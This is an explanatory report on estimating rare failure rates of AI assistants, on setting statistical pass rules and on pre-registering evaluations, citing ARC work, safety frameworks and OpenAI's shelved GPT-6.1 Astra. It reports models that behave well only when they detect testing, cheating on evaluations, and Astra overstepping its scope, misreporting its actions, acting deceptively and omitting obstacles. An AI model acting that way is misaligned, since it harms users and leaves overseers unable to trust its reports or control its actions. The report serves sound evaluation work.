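The idea of using a model's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs goes back to *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Wu and Hilton chose a setting simple enough that they could check estimates against the true probabilities. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as random English words or hexadecimal digits, and a "failure" meant that the model produced a particular next token under greedy decoding. The models had one, two or four layers, far fewer than any chatbot. Wu and Hilton used about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, while each estimation method could use only the equivalent of about 65,000 inputs.

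One group of methods uses importance sampling over inputs. The other, called activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the token. This method doesn't need to find an input that produces the token.

The better of their two versions splits each recorded activation into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, then pairs every first part with every second part, as though the two were independent. This turns 65,000 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. If the token requires both parts to be extreme, and each is extreme in 1 of 10,000 inputs, the estimate is 1 in 100 million, even if both parts are never extreme in the same recorded activation.

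But uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, particularly at the extremes. Multiplying an assistant's failure rate by its filter's has the same problem.

Importance sampling did better in these tests, but ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* argues for the other approach because finding a failing input can be practically impossible. Its example is a program that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash. Anyone can still estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. ARC also concedes that single tokens are an unrealistic target, since a developer could block a worrying token. The failures that matter involve long outputs and actions in the world.

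The ranking of these methods depends on how one scores them. Wu and Hilton used a score that is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several of their methods often returned zero. To get around this, they adjusted the estimates with a formula whose constants they had fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, from July 2026, that nobody has the true probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite. For a true rate $R$ and an estimate $\hat R$, it is

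$$L=\int_R^{\hat R}\frac{t-R}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite at zero, and $\alpha$ (unrelated to the mixing share above) sets how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. They also weight the result so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare events. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, a tenfold error then costs:

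| Setting | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\alpha=1.5$ | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $\alpha=2$ | 6.7 | 1.4 |

With $\varepsilon$ at zero, the second row is the score that Wu and Hilton used.

Parulekar and Liu compared the earlier methods with their own, which moves through activation space in stages, much as subset simulation moves through prompts. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, their method scored best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more, activation extrapolation scored best because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's importance-sampling methods often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, and the new score penalizes the resulting estimates of zero without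 adjustment.

The company should therefore decide how much harm an underestimate would do before it compares estimators. It shouldn't rely on a method's overestimates as a safety margin, because nobody knows whether the method would also overestimate on a large model. Parulekar and Liu note that all their evidence comes from the same small models and that their method can arrive at activations that no actual text would produce. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appeared about four times in the 4.3 billion inputs, which leaves a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other checks, not as a certificate of safety.

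### Where the trend breaks

All of these forecasts assume that the tail follows the same pattern beyond the data as within it. This is reasonable if, for example, thousands of small differences in wording, length and file names each make a failure slightly more or less likely, because larger samples should then contain gradually worse combinations. The assumption is wrong when something new starts to cause failures beyond the range of the data.

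Suppose the company's assistant always deletes the wrong files when a folder name contains a certain character, which happens in 1 of 50,000 tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 98% chance of containing no such folder. The ten highest scores can then lie exactly on a straight line that puts the failure rate for the worst of 100,000 tasks at 2%. The true rate is most likely 100%, because 100,000 tasks have an 86% chance of including such a folder. Even a very good fit can't reveal this problem, because the tasks on the line fail for other reasons.

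A deceptive model would be a harder version of the same case. ARC describes a model that checks for signs of whether it is in training or in use, and behaves well only in training. To catch it, evaluators would need an input distribution that gives at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in use. If the test inputs all look like tests, the trend among them does not predict what the model does elsewhere.

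Logit Path Extrapolation can go wrong even on a single task. Suppose the assistant oversteps either because it complies with a request it should refuse or because it misreads its scope. Along the path from the unsafe model to the safe one, the first kind of failure falls to 1 in a million, while the second stays at 1 in 10,000 because removing refusals doesn't affect how accurately the assistant reads its scope. With 100 samples per step, the evaluators would see only the first kind, and their forecast would be about 100 times too low.

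A new tool changes the distribution. If the company lets its assistant send email after the test, the assistant can leak a file to an outsider, which no task in the test allowed. The old line can't be used to predict such leaks, however many tasks it is based on. Jones and colleagues state that they studied only growth in the number of queries, not changes in the kind of query. They hope that past queries will often resemble future ones and suggest collecting queries through small beta tests, but a beta test without the email tool would also miss these leaks.

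An attacker who adapts breaks the assumption in another way. The forecasts treat $n$ attempts as $n$ independent draws, but a real attacker keeps the wording that nearly worked and improves it. In the worked example, an attacker who starts with the worst of the 1,000 tasks, which has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and triples that probability five times reaches 24%. On the fitted line, random sampling would need more than 300 million tasks to find one with a probability that high, while the attacker might need a few dozen attempts.

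The extrapolated line can also overstate the danger, because elicitation probabilities may stop rising at some level if a permission check blocks the worst actions outright. This mistake is less serious than understating the danger, but it could lead the company to spend its effort on the wrong problem.

### What a report has to show

An extrapolated rate can still be useful in a decision if readers can see how much of it rests on data. A report that relies on one should include the following:

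- The distribution of inputs, the number tested and the number the forecast covers. A forecast from 1,000 tasks to 100,000 should appear next to the bound that the 1,000 tasks support directly.
- The points behind the fit, and forecasts from other reasonable choices, such as the top five or top 20 scores instead of ten, or another form of tail. If these range from 0.5% to 6%, the report should give the range.
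- The uncertainty from the choice of test inputs, which evaluators can estimate by redrawing the evaluation set many times, and the extra uncertainty in the worst of $n$ inputs. A decision should rest on the upper end.
- A trial on the same system with the same definition of failure, in which the evaluators forecast from a small part of their data to a larger part that they had set aside. It should cover the same ratio as the real forecast and state how often the forecast was too low.
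- The method behind the elicitation probabilities, and a check against real failures if the evaluators used a stand-in. A ranking test like the one for Logit Path Extrapolation is not enough to support a rate.
- The changes that would make the forecast invalid, including new tools, new kinds of user and attackers who can try repeatedly.

The trial can only show that the trend continues within the data. A company with 30,000 measured tasks can test a forecast from 300 tasks to 30,000, but it still has to assume that the trend continues from 30,000 to 3 million.

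For this reason, a high forecast deserves more weight than a low one. If the line predicts that the worst of next month's tasks will fail half the time, the company has good grounds to delay the release or run more tests. A low forecast could mean that the assistant is safe or that the tests missed a trigger. By the rule of three, if 1,000 tasks don't include the trigger, the failure rate could still be three times the company's limit, and fitting a line to those tasks can't lower that bound.

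## Turning a tolerable failure rate into a pass rule

This report has so far taken the company's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 tasks as given. The limit should be based on the harm that failures would do. The evaluators then need a rule that assigns a pass or fail to every possible test result.

### From harm to a rate

Let $T$ be the number of tasks the assistant will do in a month, $h$ the average harm from a failure that nothing stops, $g$ the share of failures that later safeguards catch, and $H$ the monthly harm that the company judges acceptable. At a failure rate of $R$, the expected harm is $TRh(1-g)$, so the highest tolerable rate is

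$$R^*=\frac{H}{T\,h\,(1-g)}.$$

Suppose the assistant does 30,000 tasks a month and an uncaught failure costs 500 dollars on average to fix. A permission check and nightly backups catch 80% of failures, and the company accepts 3,000 dollars of damage a month. The tolerable failure rate is then $3{,}000/(30{,}000\times500\times0.2)$, or 1 in 1,000 tasks.

This limit applies to the assistant's own failures, before the safeguards act. If the evaluators leave the safeguards on during the test and count only what gets through, the limit is 0.2 in 1,000. They could easily use the first limit here by mistake, which would count the safeguards' effect twice, once in the formula and once in the test.

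None of the inputs is known exactly. The table varies one at a time and then all three together:

| Input | Low | Central | High | Limit per 1,000 tasks, from low to high input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks a month | 15,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 2 to 0.5 |
| Harm per uncaught failure, dollars | 100 | 500 | 2,500 | 5 to 0.2 |
| Share of failures that safeguards miss | 10% | 20% | 40% | 2 to 0.5 |
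| All three together | | | | 20 to 0.05 |

The extremes in the last row are unlikely, since all three guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, and each range covers 90% of the plausible values, then 90% of the plausible limits lie between 0.15 and 6.6 in 1,000. The central limit is also a little high, because high values of harm pull the average of $Th(1-g)$ up to about 1.9 times its central value. To keep expected damage at 3,000 dollars, a company needs a limit of about 0.5 in 1,000.

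Rare disasters can account for most of the average harm. If one uncaught failure in 1,000 destroys a database worth 2 million dollars, the average harm per uncaught failure rises from 500 to 2,500 dollars and the limit drops to 0.2 in 1,000. Setting a separate, much lower limit for destructive failures makes more sense than applying this limit to minor failures such as misplaced files.

### Absolute and relative limits

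A limit derived from harm is an absolute failure rate in ordinary use, where the harm happens, so evaluators who test on deliberately difficult tasks have to convert it before they can apply it. Developers often avoid that problem by comparing a new model with an older one on the same tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a grader overcounts by the same factor for both models, the ratio is still correct.

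The comparison can give a different result on another test. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that in simulations Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on. A rule of "no worse than Sol" would have passed Astra on the first test and failed it on this one.

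A relative limit can also let the failure rate rise over successive releases. If each release may fail 10% more often than the last, the tenth may have 2.6 times the original failure rate. Even an unchanged failure rate does twice the harm when customers use the assistant twice as much. Comparing models also takes many runs. For an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1 in 1,000 to 0.5 in 1,000, the company would need about 37,000 independent runs of each model. OpenAI warns that changes in graders, policies and datasets make scores from different system cards hard to compare, so the company has to rerun the old model too.

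A human baseline is easier to explain to customers. Suppose the company's administrators overstepped in 10 of 5,000 logged tasks, or 2 in 1,000. The 95% interval for their true rate runs from about 1 to 3.7 in 1,000, so a cautious company would set the limit near 1 in 1,000. It would have to grade the administrators and the assistant by the same rules on the same kinds of task. Even then, equal rates can mean unequal harm, because a flaw in the assistant affects every copy at once rather than one person's work.

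The absolute limit is the best basis for the company's decision because only it takes into account changes in how the assistant is used and how serious its failures are. A comparison with the old assistant is still useful as a second condition, because a sharp rise in failures is worth investigating even when the new rate is within the limit.

### Why the rule needs the upper bound

The obvious rule is to pass the assistant if it fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000 test runs. But this rewards small tests. Take an assistant that really fails in 3 of 1,000 tasks:

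| Runs in the test | Chance of passing on the observed rate | Chance of passing on the upper confidence bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 74% | 0 |
| 500 | 22% | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.6% | 0.01% |

This assistant will probably not fail in 100 runs, which would give an observed failure rate of zero. A team under pressure to release would therefore have an incentive to test as little as possible.

The better rule uses the upper confidence bound. If $x$ of $n$ runs fail and $U(x,n)$ is the 95% upper bound, the assistant passes when

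$$U(x,n)\le R^*.$$

After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3%, so a team can't pass by getting lucky on a small test. Under this rule, more testing helps a team with a good assistant, because the bound falls as clean runs accumulate.

### Two ways to be wrong

A test can pass an assistant whose failure rate exceeds the limit or reject one whose rate is well below it. With a 95% bound, an assistant exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a worse one has a smaller chance. The chance of rejecting an assistant well below the limit depends on how many failures the plan tolerates.

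With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the zero-failure plan derived earlier takes 2,995 runs. To tolerate one failure at the same confidence, the company needs 4,742 runs, and to tolerate two it needs 6,294. These are the smallest $n$ for which an assistant at the limit has at most a 5% chance of producing no more than $c$ failures:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}R^{*\,i}(1-R^*)^{n-i}\le0.05.$$

The three plans treat good assistants very differently:

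| True failures per 1,000 tasks | 2,995 runs, no failures | 4,742 runs, at most one | 6,294 runs, at most two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 86% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 75% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

The plan that allows no failures is no stricter than the others toward an assistant at the limit, but it is harder on good ones. An assistant that fails once in 10,000 tasks, ten times better than required, would fail this plan 26% of the time, which might lead to a month of unnecessary repairs. The second plan reduces that rate to 8% with 1,747 more runs, which is probably worth the money.

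Under all three plans, an assistant whose failure rate is half the tolerated rate would usually fail the test. To pass such an assistant 90% of the time, the company would need about 25,500 runs and would have to accept up to 17 failures. It may prefer to aim for an assistant with a failure rate well below the limit. All of these counts assume independent runs. If runs within a task family are similar, the company would need to multiply the counts by the design effect.

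### Several behaviours at once

The company might also test for other behaviours, such as leaking passwords, inventing results and hiding mistakes, making 20 in all. Suppose the true rate of each behaviour is 1 in 10,000 and the evaluators use the second plan for each, with independent runs. The assistant then has a 92% chance of passing any one test but only an 18% chance of passing all 20, since $0.9175^{20}\approx0.18$.

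The table compares that assistant with another that leaks passwords in 1 of 100 tasks and is just as good on the other 19 behaviours:

| Rule | Total runs | 1 in 10,000 on all 20 | 1 in 100 on one behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass all 20, at most one failure in 4,742 runs each | 94,840 | 18% | Practically 0 |
| Pass at least 18 of the same 20 tests | 94,840 | 77% | 53% |
| Add up all the failures and apply the limit to the average | 94,840 | Practically 100% | Over 99% |
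| Pass all 20, at most four failures in about 9,150 runs each | 183,000 | 95% | Practically 0 |

The middle two rules pass the good assistant more often, but they also pass an assistant that leaks at ten times the limit. Adding up failures is reasonable only when they are interchangeable, for example when each costs about the same to repair and the company cares only about the total bill. If every limit matters, the last rule is the best of the four, although it requires nearly twice as many runs.

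Statisticians usually make each test stricter when they run many, but the company doesn't need to if its only claim is that every behaviour is below its limit. If one behaviour is at or above its limit, the company would make that claim falsely only if the assistant passed the test for that behaviour, which happens at most 5% of the time.

If all 20 failure rates were exactly at the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one behaviour would pass and appear on a list of those that passed. To keep that chance below 5%, each test would need 99.75% confidence, which takes 5,989 runs without a failure.

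### Undecided results and single disasters

A result that doesn't justify a pass may not prove that the assistant is over the limit. Three failures in 4,742 runs give an observed rate of 0.63 in 1,000, with an upper bound of 1.6. The evaluators can also calculate a 95% lower bound and call the result a fail only when that bound is above the limit. With 4,742 runs, zero or one failure is then a pass, two to nine are undecided, and ten or more are a fail.

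The rule has to specify what happens after an undecided result. The company should not release the assistant on that basis, but it could keep it in a restricted trial, repair it, or pay for more runs. Simply continuing the old test is a mistake, because each extension gives the assistant another chance to pass. Suppose the evaluators start with the zero-failure plan, extend it to 4,742 runs after a disappointing result, and extend it again to 6,294. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the tolerable limit would then pass 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually pass.

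Some failures are so serious that a single one should fail the assistant on the whole test, however well it did otherwise. Irreversibly deleting a customer's database is an example. Suppose the company tolerates such a deletion in 1 of 10 million tasks. An assistant that meets this limit has at most about a 0.05% chance of deleting a database in 4,742 runs, so a single deletion is strong evidence that its true rate is much higher than the limit.

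This rule can reject an assistant but can't show that one is safe enough. An assistant that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks, which is 100 times the tolerable rate, would still complete the test without a deletion 95% of the time. The company therefore has to prevent deletions some other way, such as by not giving the assistant permission to delete.

### Stopping early

Evaluators can stop a test of fixed size early once its outcome can't change. With the second plan, they can stop at the second failure if they only need to know whether the assistant passed. For an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit, the test then takes about 1,940 runs on average.

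The statistician Abraham Wald designed a more flexible test in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two rates, here $p_0=0.001$ (the limit) and $p_1=0.0001$ (an assistant that the company wants to pass). After $x$ failures in $n$ runs, the likelihood ratio measures how much better the lower rate explains the results:

$$L_n=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-x}.$$

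The ratio starts at 1. Each clean run multiplies it by 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. The evaluators pass the assistant when the ratio reaches 20 and fail it when the ratio falls to 0.08.

Testers can check the ratio after every run without inflating the error rate. If the assistant's failure rate is at the limit, the ratio's expected value stays at 1 however long the test continues. Because the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. By the same argument, if the assistant's failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the ratio has at most an 8% chance of ever falling to 0.08.

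The assistant passes after 3,327 clean runs, and each failure adds about 2,557 runs to that requirement. It fails the test if its second failure comes within the first 2,309 runs or its third within the first 4,866. An assistant with a failure rate at the limit passes 4.9% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes about 97% of the time. These pass rates are similar to those of the plan with 6,294 runs, but this test takes only about 2,300 runs on average for an assistant at the limit and 4,200 for one at 1 in 10,000.

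If an assistant's failure rate is between the two rates, at around 0.4 in 1,000, the ratio can go a long time without reaching either stopping threshold. The company should set a maximum number of runs and call the result undecided if the test gets that far without a decision. It also has to shuffle the tasks from all the families together, or the test might stop before reaching the family in which the assistant fails.

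A confidence sequence gives an upper bound after every run, and all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The evaluators can then stop for any reason, including an empty budget. One construction replaces the single rate $p_1$ with an average over many possible rates, using a $\text{Beta}(1,1000)$ distribution as the weights. After $n$ clean runs, it rules out every rate $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05\cdot\frac{1{,}000}{n+1{,}000}.$$

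Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 this way takes about 4,740 clean runs, compared with 2,995 in a test of fixed size. The extra 1,745 runs are needed because testers are free to stop at any time.

### What developers commit to

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will judge severe risks and when they will add safeguards or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best provisions of all 12 would score 51%.

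The frameworks are especially weak on the parts a pass rule needs. None states a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI's framework, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't make clear what probability of such harm would be acceptable. In the formula above, it gives a value for $h$ but none for $H$. Hardly any of the companies describe seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept, although most of the people at risk don't work for them.

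Stelling and colleagues also looked for measurable thresholds for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%, and no company scored above 10% on this criterion. A few frameworks have numerical thresholds for capabilities. One of OpenAI's is achieving a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a model could stay below them while regularly overstepping its scope.

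The Future of Life Institute describes two exceptions in an indicator published in November 2025, both numerical limits that xAI set on its models' behaviour. xAI aims for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. The institute notes that xAI doesn't connect these limits to any threat scenario or specific safeguards, which may be why Stelling and colleagues gave them little credit.

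A limit of 1 in 20 still needs a test size and a confidence level. If a model answered 4 of 100 restricted questions, its observed rate would be within the limit, but the 95% upper bound would be 8.9%. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate was below 5% would take at least 59 questions with no forbidden answers. The limit for dishonesty is much looser, and a model could meet it while lying in 49% of cases.

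These low scores should be read with some caution. They measure what companies have put in writing, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more internally. Their organization, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Both reviews cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced with a third version in February 2026. OpenAI's releases in September and November 2026 still used the levels "High" and "Critical", and the card for GPT-6 Astra describes the Critical level for cybersecurity in words, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

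The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for "clear and measurable thresholds", a justification for them and a safety margin, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company worried about such fines has a reason to keep its commitments vague.

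### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The reason was almost exactly the failure that the company in the example is testing for. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". She said it also fell short in how it told users what work it had done. In some tests it had not accurately disclosed its actions, and it was more deceptive overall than its predecessor. Mint adds that it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used external tools when that was unsafe.

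The published accounts give no number of runs, failure rate, limit or margin of error. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists tests of whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its coding work or admits that a search tool is broken, but nobody has said which tests determined what happened to GPT-6.1. The card also mentions new "blocking" alignment evaluations before internal use, but neither its overview nor its account of internal deployment gives a pass mark for them.

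Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting had been one of the two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The problem may well be much smaller in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have accepted it in exchange for something else. Without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard applied to GPT-6.1 or OpenAI relaxed that standard.

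### The case for judgement

Developers have serious reasons not to commit to a number. One is a trade-off that Jain described and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains. The model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task, and OpenAI finds it hard to make a model persistent without making it overstep. A limit on out-of-scope actions alone would favour an assistant that gives up at the first obstacle. The company can address this by adding a second limit, on tasks the assistant abandons without good reason.

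A second reason is that nobody knows the right number. Anthropic has written that it is "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold", as quoted by the Future of Life Institute. The range of 0.15 to 6.6 in 1,000 for a simple office assistant suggests this uncertainty is real, and it must be far greater for a biological weapon. Still, a developer that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it names one. Stelling and colleagues argue that stating a tolerance at least lets others examine that level and notice if the developer loosens it. Uncertainty about the limit is a good reason to add a safety margin and to revise the number between releases.

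The best argument for judgement is that a test can miss important problems. OpenAI amended its card for GPT-6 Astra to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the results together with the model's awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. An experienced reviewer who reads the transcripts may find a kind of failure that the rule doesn't cover, or signs that the assistant behaved well only because it recognized the test.

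This is an argument for letting people stop a release that passed the test. It gives much weaker support for letting them approve one that failed, because commercial pressure is strongest in that case. The company could therefore let its reviewers veto a pass but not overturn a fail. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on judgement alone, but would have needed to show that GPT-6.2 was within a stated limit before releasing it.

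## Registering the pass rule before the results

A limit constrains a developer only if nobody who has seen the results can change it or the way failures are counted. Pre-registration prevents such changes. Before running the test, the evaluators record their hypotheses, method and pass rule in a dated form that they can't alter. *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 protocol for AI evaluations by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, reports that regulators in most countries require pre-registration for clinical trials, and that many psychology and physics journals require or reward it.

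### How an assistant at the limit can pass

Suppose the company's assistant fails in exactly 1 of 1,000 tasks. Under the plan that requires 2,995 runs without a failure, it has a 5% chance of passing. If the company gets five fresh attempts and reports only a pass, the chance is

$$1-0.95^5=0.23.$$

With 14 attempts, an assistant that fails in 1 of 1,000 tasks has a 51% chance of passing at least once. Every statement in the published report could still be true, since the company did run 2,995 tasks without a failure. Hidden attempts also raise the failure rate at which an assistant has a 5% chance of passing. The plan set that rate at 1 in 1,000 tasks, but five attempts raise it to 1.5 in 1,000.

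Repeating a test does no harm if the company declares the repeats beforehand. To allow five attempts and keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%, the company would need 4,583 clean runs in a single attempt instead of 2,995.

The result of a single test can also depend on how it is scored. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes because the model had reached the required result. Each of these choices is reasonable, but the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so anyone who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results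 can pick the one that supports the conclusion they want.

The company has the same freedom in choosing its severity cutoff. In the earlier invented results, the assistant exceeded the limit if unauthorized reading counted as a failure, but not if only unauthorized changes counted.

### A registration on one page

The company might register a claim about only the ten held-out families, so that the evaluators don't have to assume anything about how well those families represent others.

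| Item | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The assistant steps out of scope in fewer than 1 of 1,000 tasks, on average over the ten held-out families. |
| Model and settings | Build 4.2, at temperature 1.0, with the instructions and tools that customers will get. |
| Reference distribution | The ten held-out families, with equal weight. The testers draw 700 different tasks at random from each family and run each task once. |
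| Families and holders | An outside testing firm holds the ten families and runs the test. The company holds the 20 development families and reports results on them separately. Those results don't affect the decision. |
| Grader and severity cut | A failure is any attempt to change or delete something outside the scope, even if a permission check blocks it. An automated grader reads the transcripts and server logs. Reviewers read every flagged run and 1,000 unflagged ones. The firm mixes in 100 known failures. If the grader flags fewer than 96 of them, or the reviewers find a failure among the unflagged runs, they read all the runs. |
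| Estimator | Confirmed failures divided by 7,000, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound. The firm divides the bound by 0.9 to allow for a grader that misses one failure in ten. |
| Number of runs | 7,000. |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees a count until all 7,000 runs are complete. The firm stops early only if the assistant irreversibly deletes a database outside its scope. |
| Exclusions | The firm replaces a run only if its own servers crashed. An engineer who can't see the grade makes that decision. With more than 70 replacements, the result is undecided. |
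| Pass rule | Pass with 0 to 2 confirmed failures. Undecided with 3 to 12. Fail with 13 or more, or with one irreversible deletion of a database. |
| Action | After a pass, the company may release the assistant unless its reviewers object. An undecided result allows only a restricted trial. A failed assistant stays on the test servers. Any new test needs a new registration and ten new families. |
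| Earlier attempts | None for this release. The firm will publish the number of tests it has run on this assistant. |
| Deviations | The company and the firm may amend the plan, with a date and a reason, until the firm opens the results. The report lists every later departure and gives the result with and without it. The less favorable result decides. |

With a perfect grader, a rule that allows two failures would require 6,294 runs. The other 706 runs make up for failures that this grader may miss. If it catches exactly 90% of failures, an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit passes 5% of the time, and one that fails in 1 of 10,000 tasks passes 97% of the time.

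The row on exclusions matters a great deal when there are so few failures. Evaluators who see three failures might persuade themselves that one of the tasks was unfair. If they can always discard one failure this way, an assistant at the limit passes 13% of the time. The engineer who decides whether a server crashed must therefore not know how the assistant did.

Before registering the pass rule, the company can give the draft and a set of invented results to two people who didn't write it. If they reach different verdicts, the wording is too vague.

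### Keeping pilot runs apart

Evaluators need pilot runs to find out whether the servers work, what a run costs and whether the grader interprets the logs correctly. The company should take its pilot tasks from the development families, finish the pilot before it registers the pass rule, and leave those runs out of the 7,000. The testing firm can check the held-out families on an old version of the assistant and on the model known to misbehave, but not on the new build.

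Counting a pilot only when it goes well makes the test easier to pass. Suppose the company runs 1,000 tasks under the 2,995-run plan. If none fail, it counts them and runs 1,995 more. If any fail, it calls the 1,000 tasks a pilot and starts again. An assistant whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit then passes 8.2% of the time instead of 5%.

Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to run pilots after registration and document any adjustments that follow, which lets outsiders see what the pilot changed. For a pass rule, however, piloting first is safer, because readers will always wonder whether the results prompted an amendment made after some runs on the new model.

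### How an outsider can check the order of events

The simplest method is to use a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which records when it received a plan and can keep the plan hidden until the researchers choose to publish it. A company that doesn't want to share its plan even on those terms can instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, and have an independent service sign the hash together with the time. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. With the standard method SHA-256, changing a single character of the plan gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second plan with the same hash. The company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, because an outsider could otherwise hash guesses at a short plan until one matched.

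PRML, an open-source tool described in its developer's funding request on Manifund, combines these steps. The evaluator fills in nine fields, and the tool hashes them and obtains the timestamp. The developer claims only that it "proves the bar was locked first", not that the result is correct. Even that claim is a little too strong, because PRML can't yet link a plan to evidence from the run. A company could run its test in secret, write a plan to fit the outcome, timestamp the plan and announce the result a month later.

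A hash also can't prove that there were no other plans. The company could timestamp five plans with different severity cuts and reveal only the one under which its assistant passed. Registries make this harder. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, note that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF makes plans public after an embargo. A company could still spread its plans across several registries. Outside review helps prevent a company from registering a plan after it has collected the results. As Carro and colleagues point out, a reviewer may ask for a small change to the plan, and results the company had secretly collected would then no longer follow it.

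The strongest evidence that a company registered its plan before running the test is that the test required something that didn't exist, or that the company didn't have, when it registered. If an outside firm holds the tasks and releases them only after it receives the plan, the company can't have run them earlier. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a similar approach by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is testing models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. A cheaper option is to choose the tasks with a random number that nobody can know in advance, such as next week's lottery result.

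| Method | Did the plan exist by the stated date? | Did the run come later? | Were there other attempts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public registry | Yes | Not proven | Visible only if the company registered them |
| Timestamped hash | Yes, once the company releases the plan | Not proven | Not visible |
| Outside custody of the tasks | Yes, if the holder receives the plan first | Yes | The holder can count attempts on its own tasks |

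Custody depends on the holder's honesty, and a firm that relies on the company for income may be reluctant to report a fifth attempt. The company can combine the methods by giving the plan to the firm and publishing the plan's hash on the same day.

### What current guidance asks for

PREP-Eval gives the fullest instructions. It divides an evaluation into six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the conclusions. At the end of the third phase, before any full data collection, evaluators submit their goals, methods and planned analysis to a timestamped repository, publicly or privately. At the end of the sixth, they add a final report that explains every deviation. Carro and colleagues also apply the protocol to red-teaming, where they want evaluators to estimate risk from the probability and impact of the problems found rather than list as many problems as possible.

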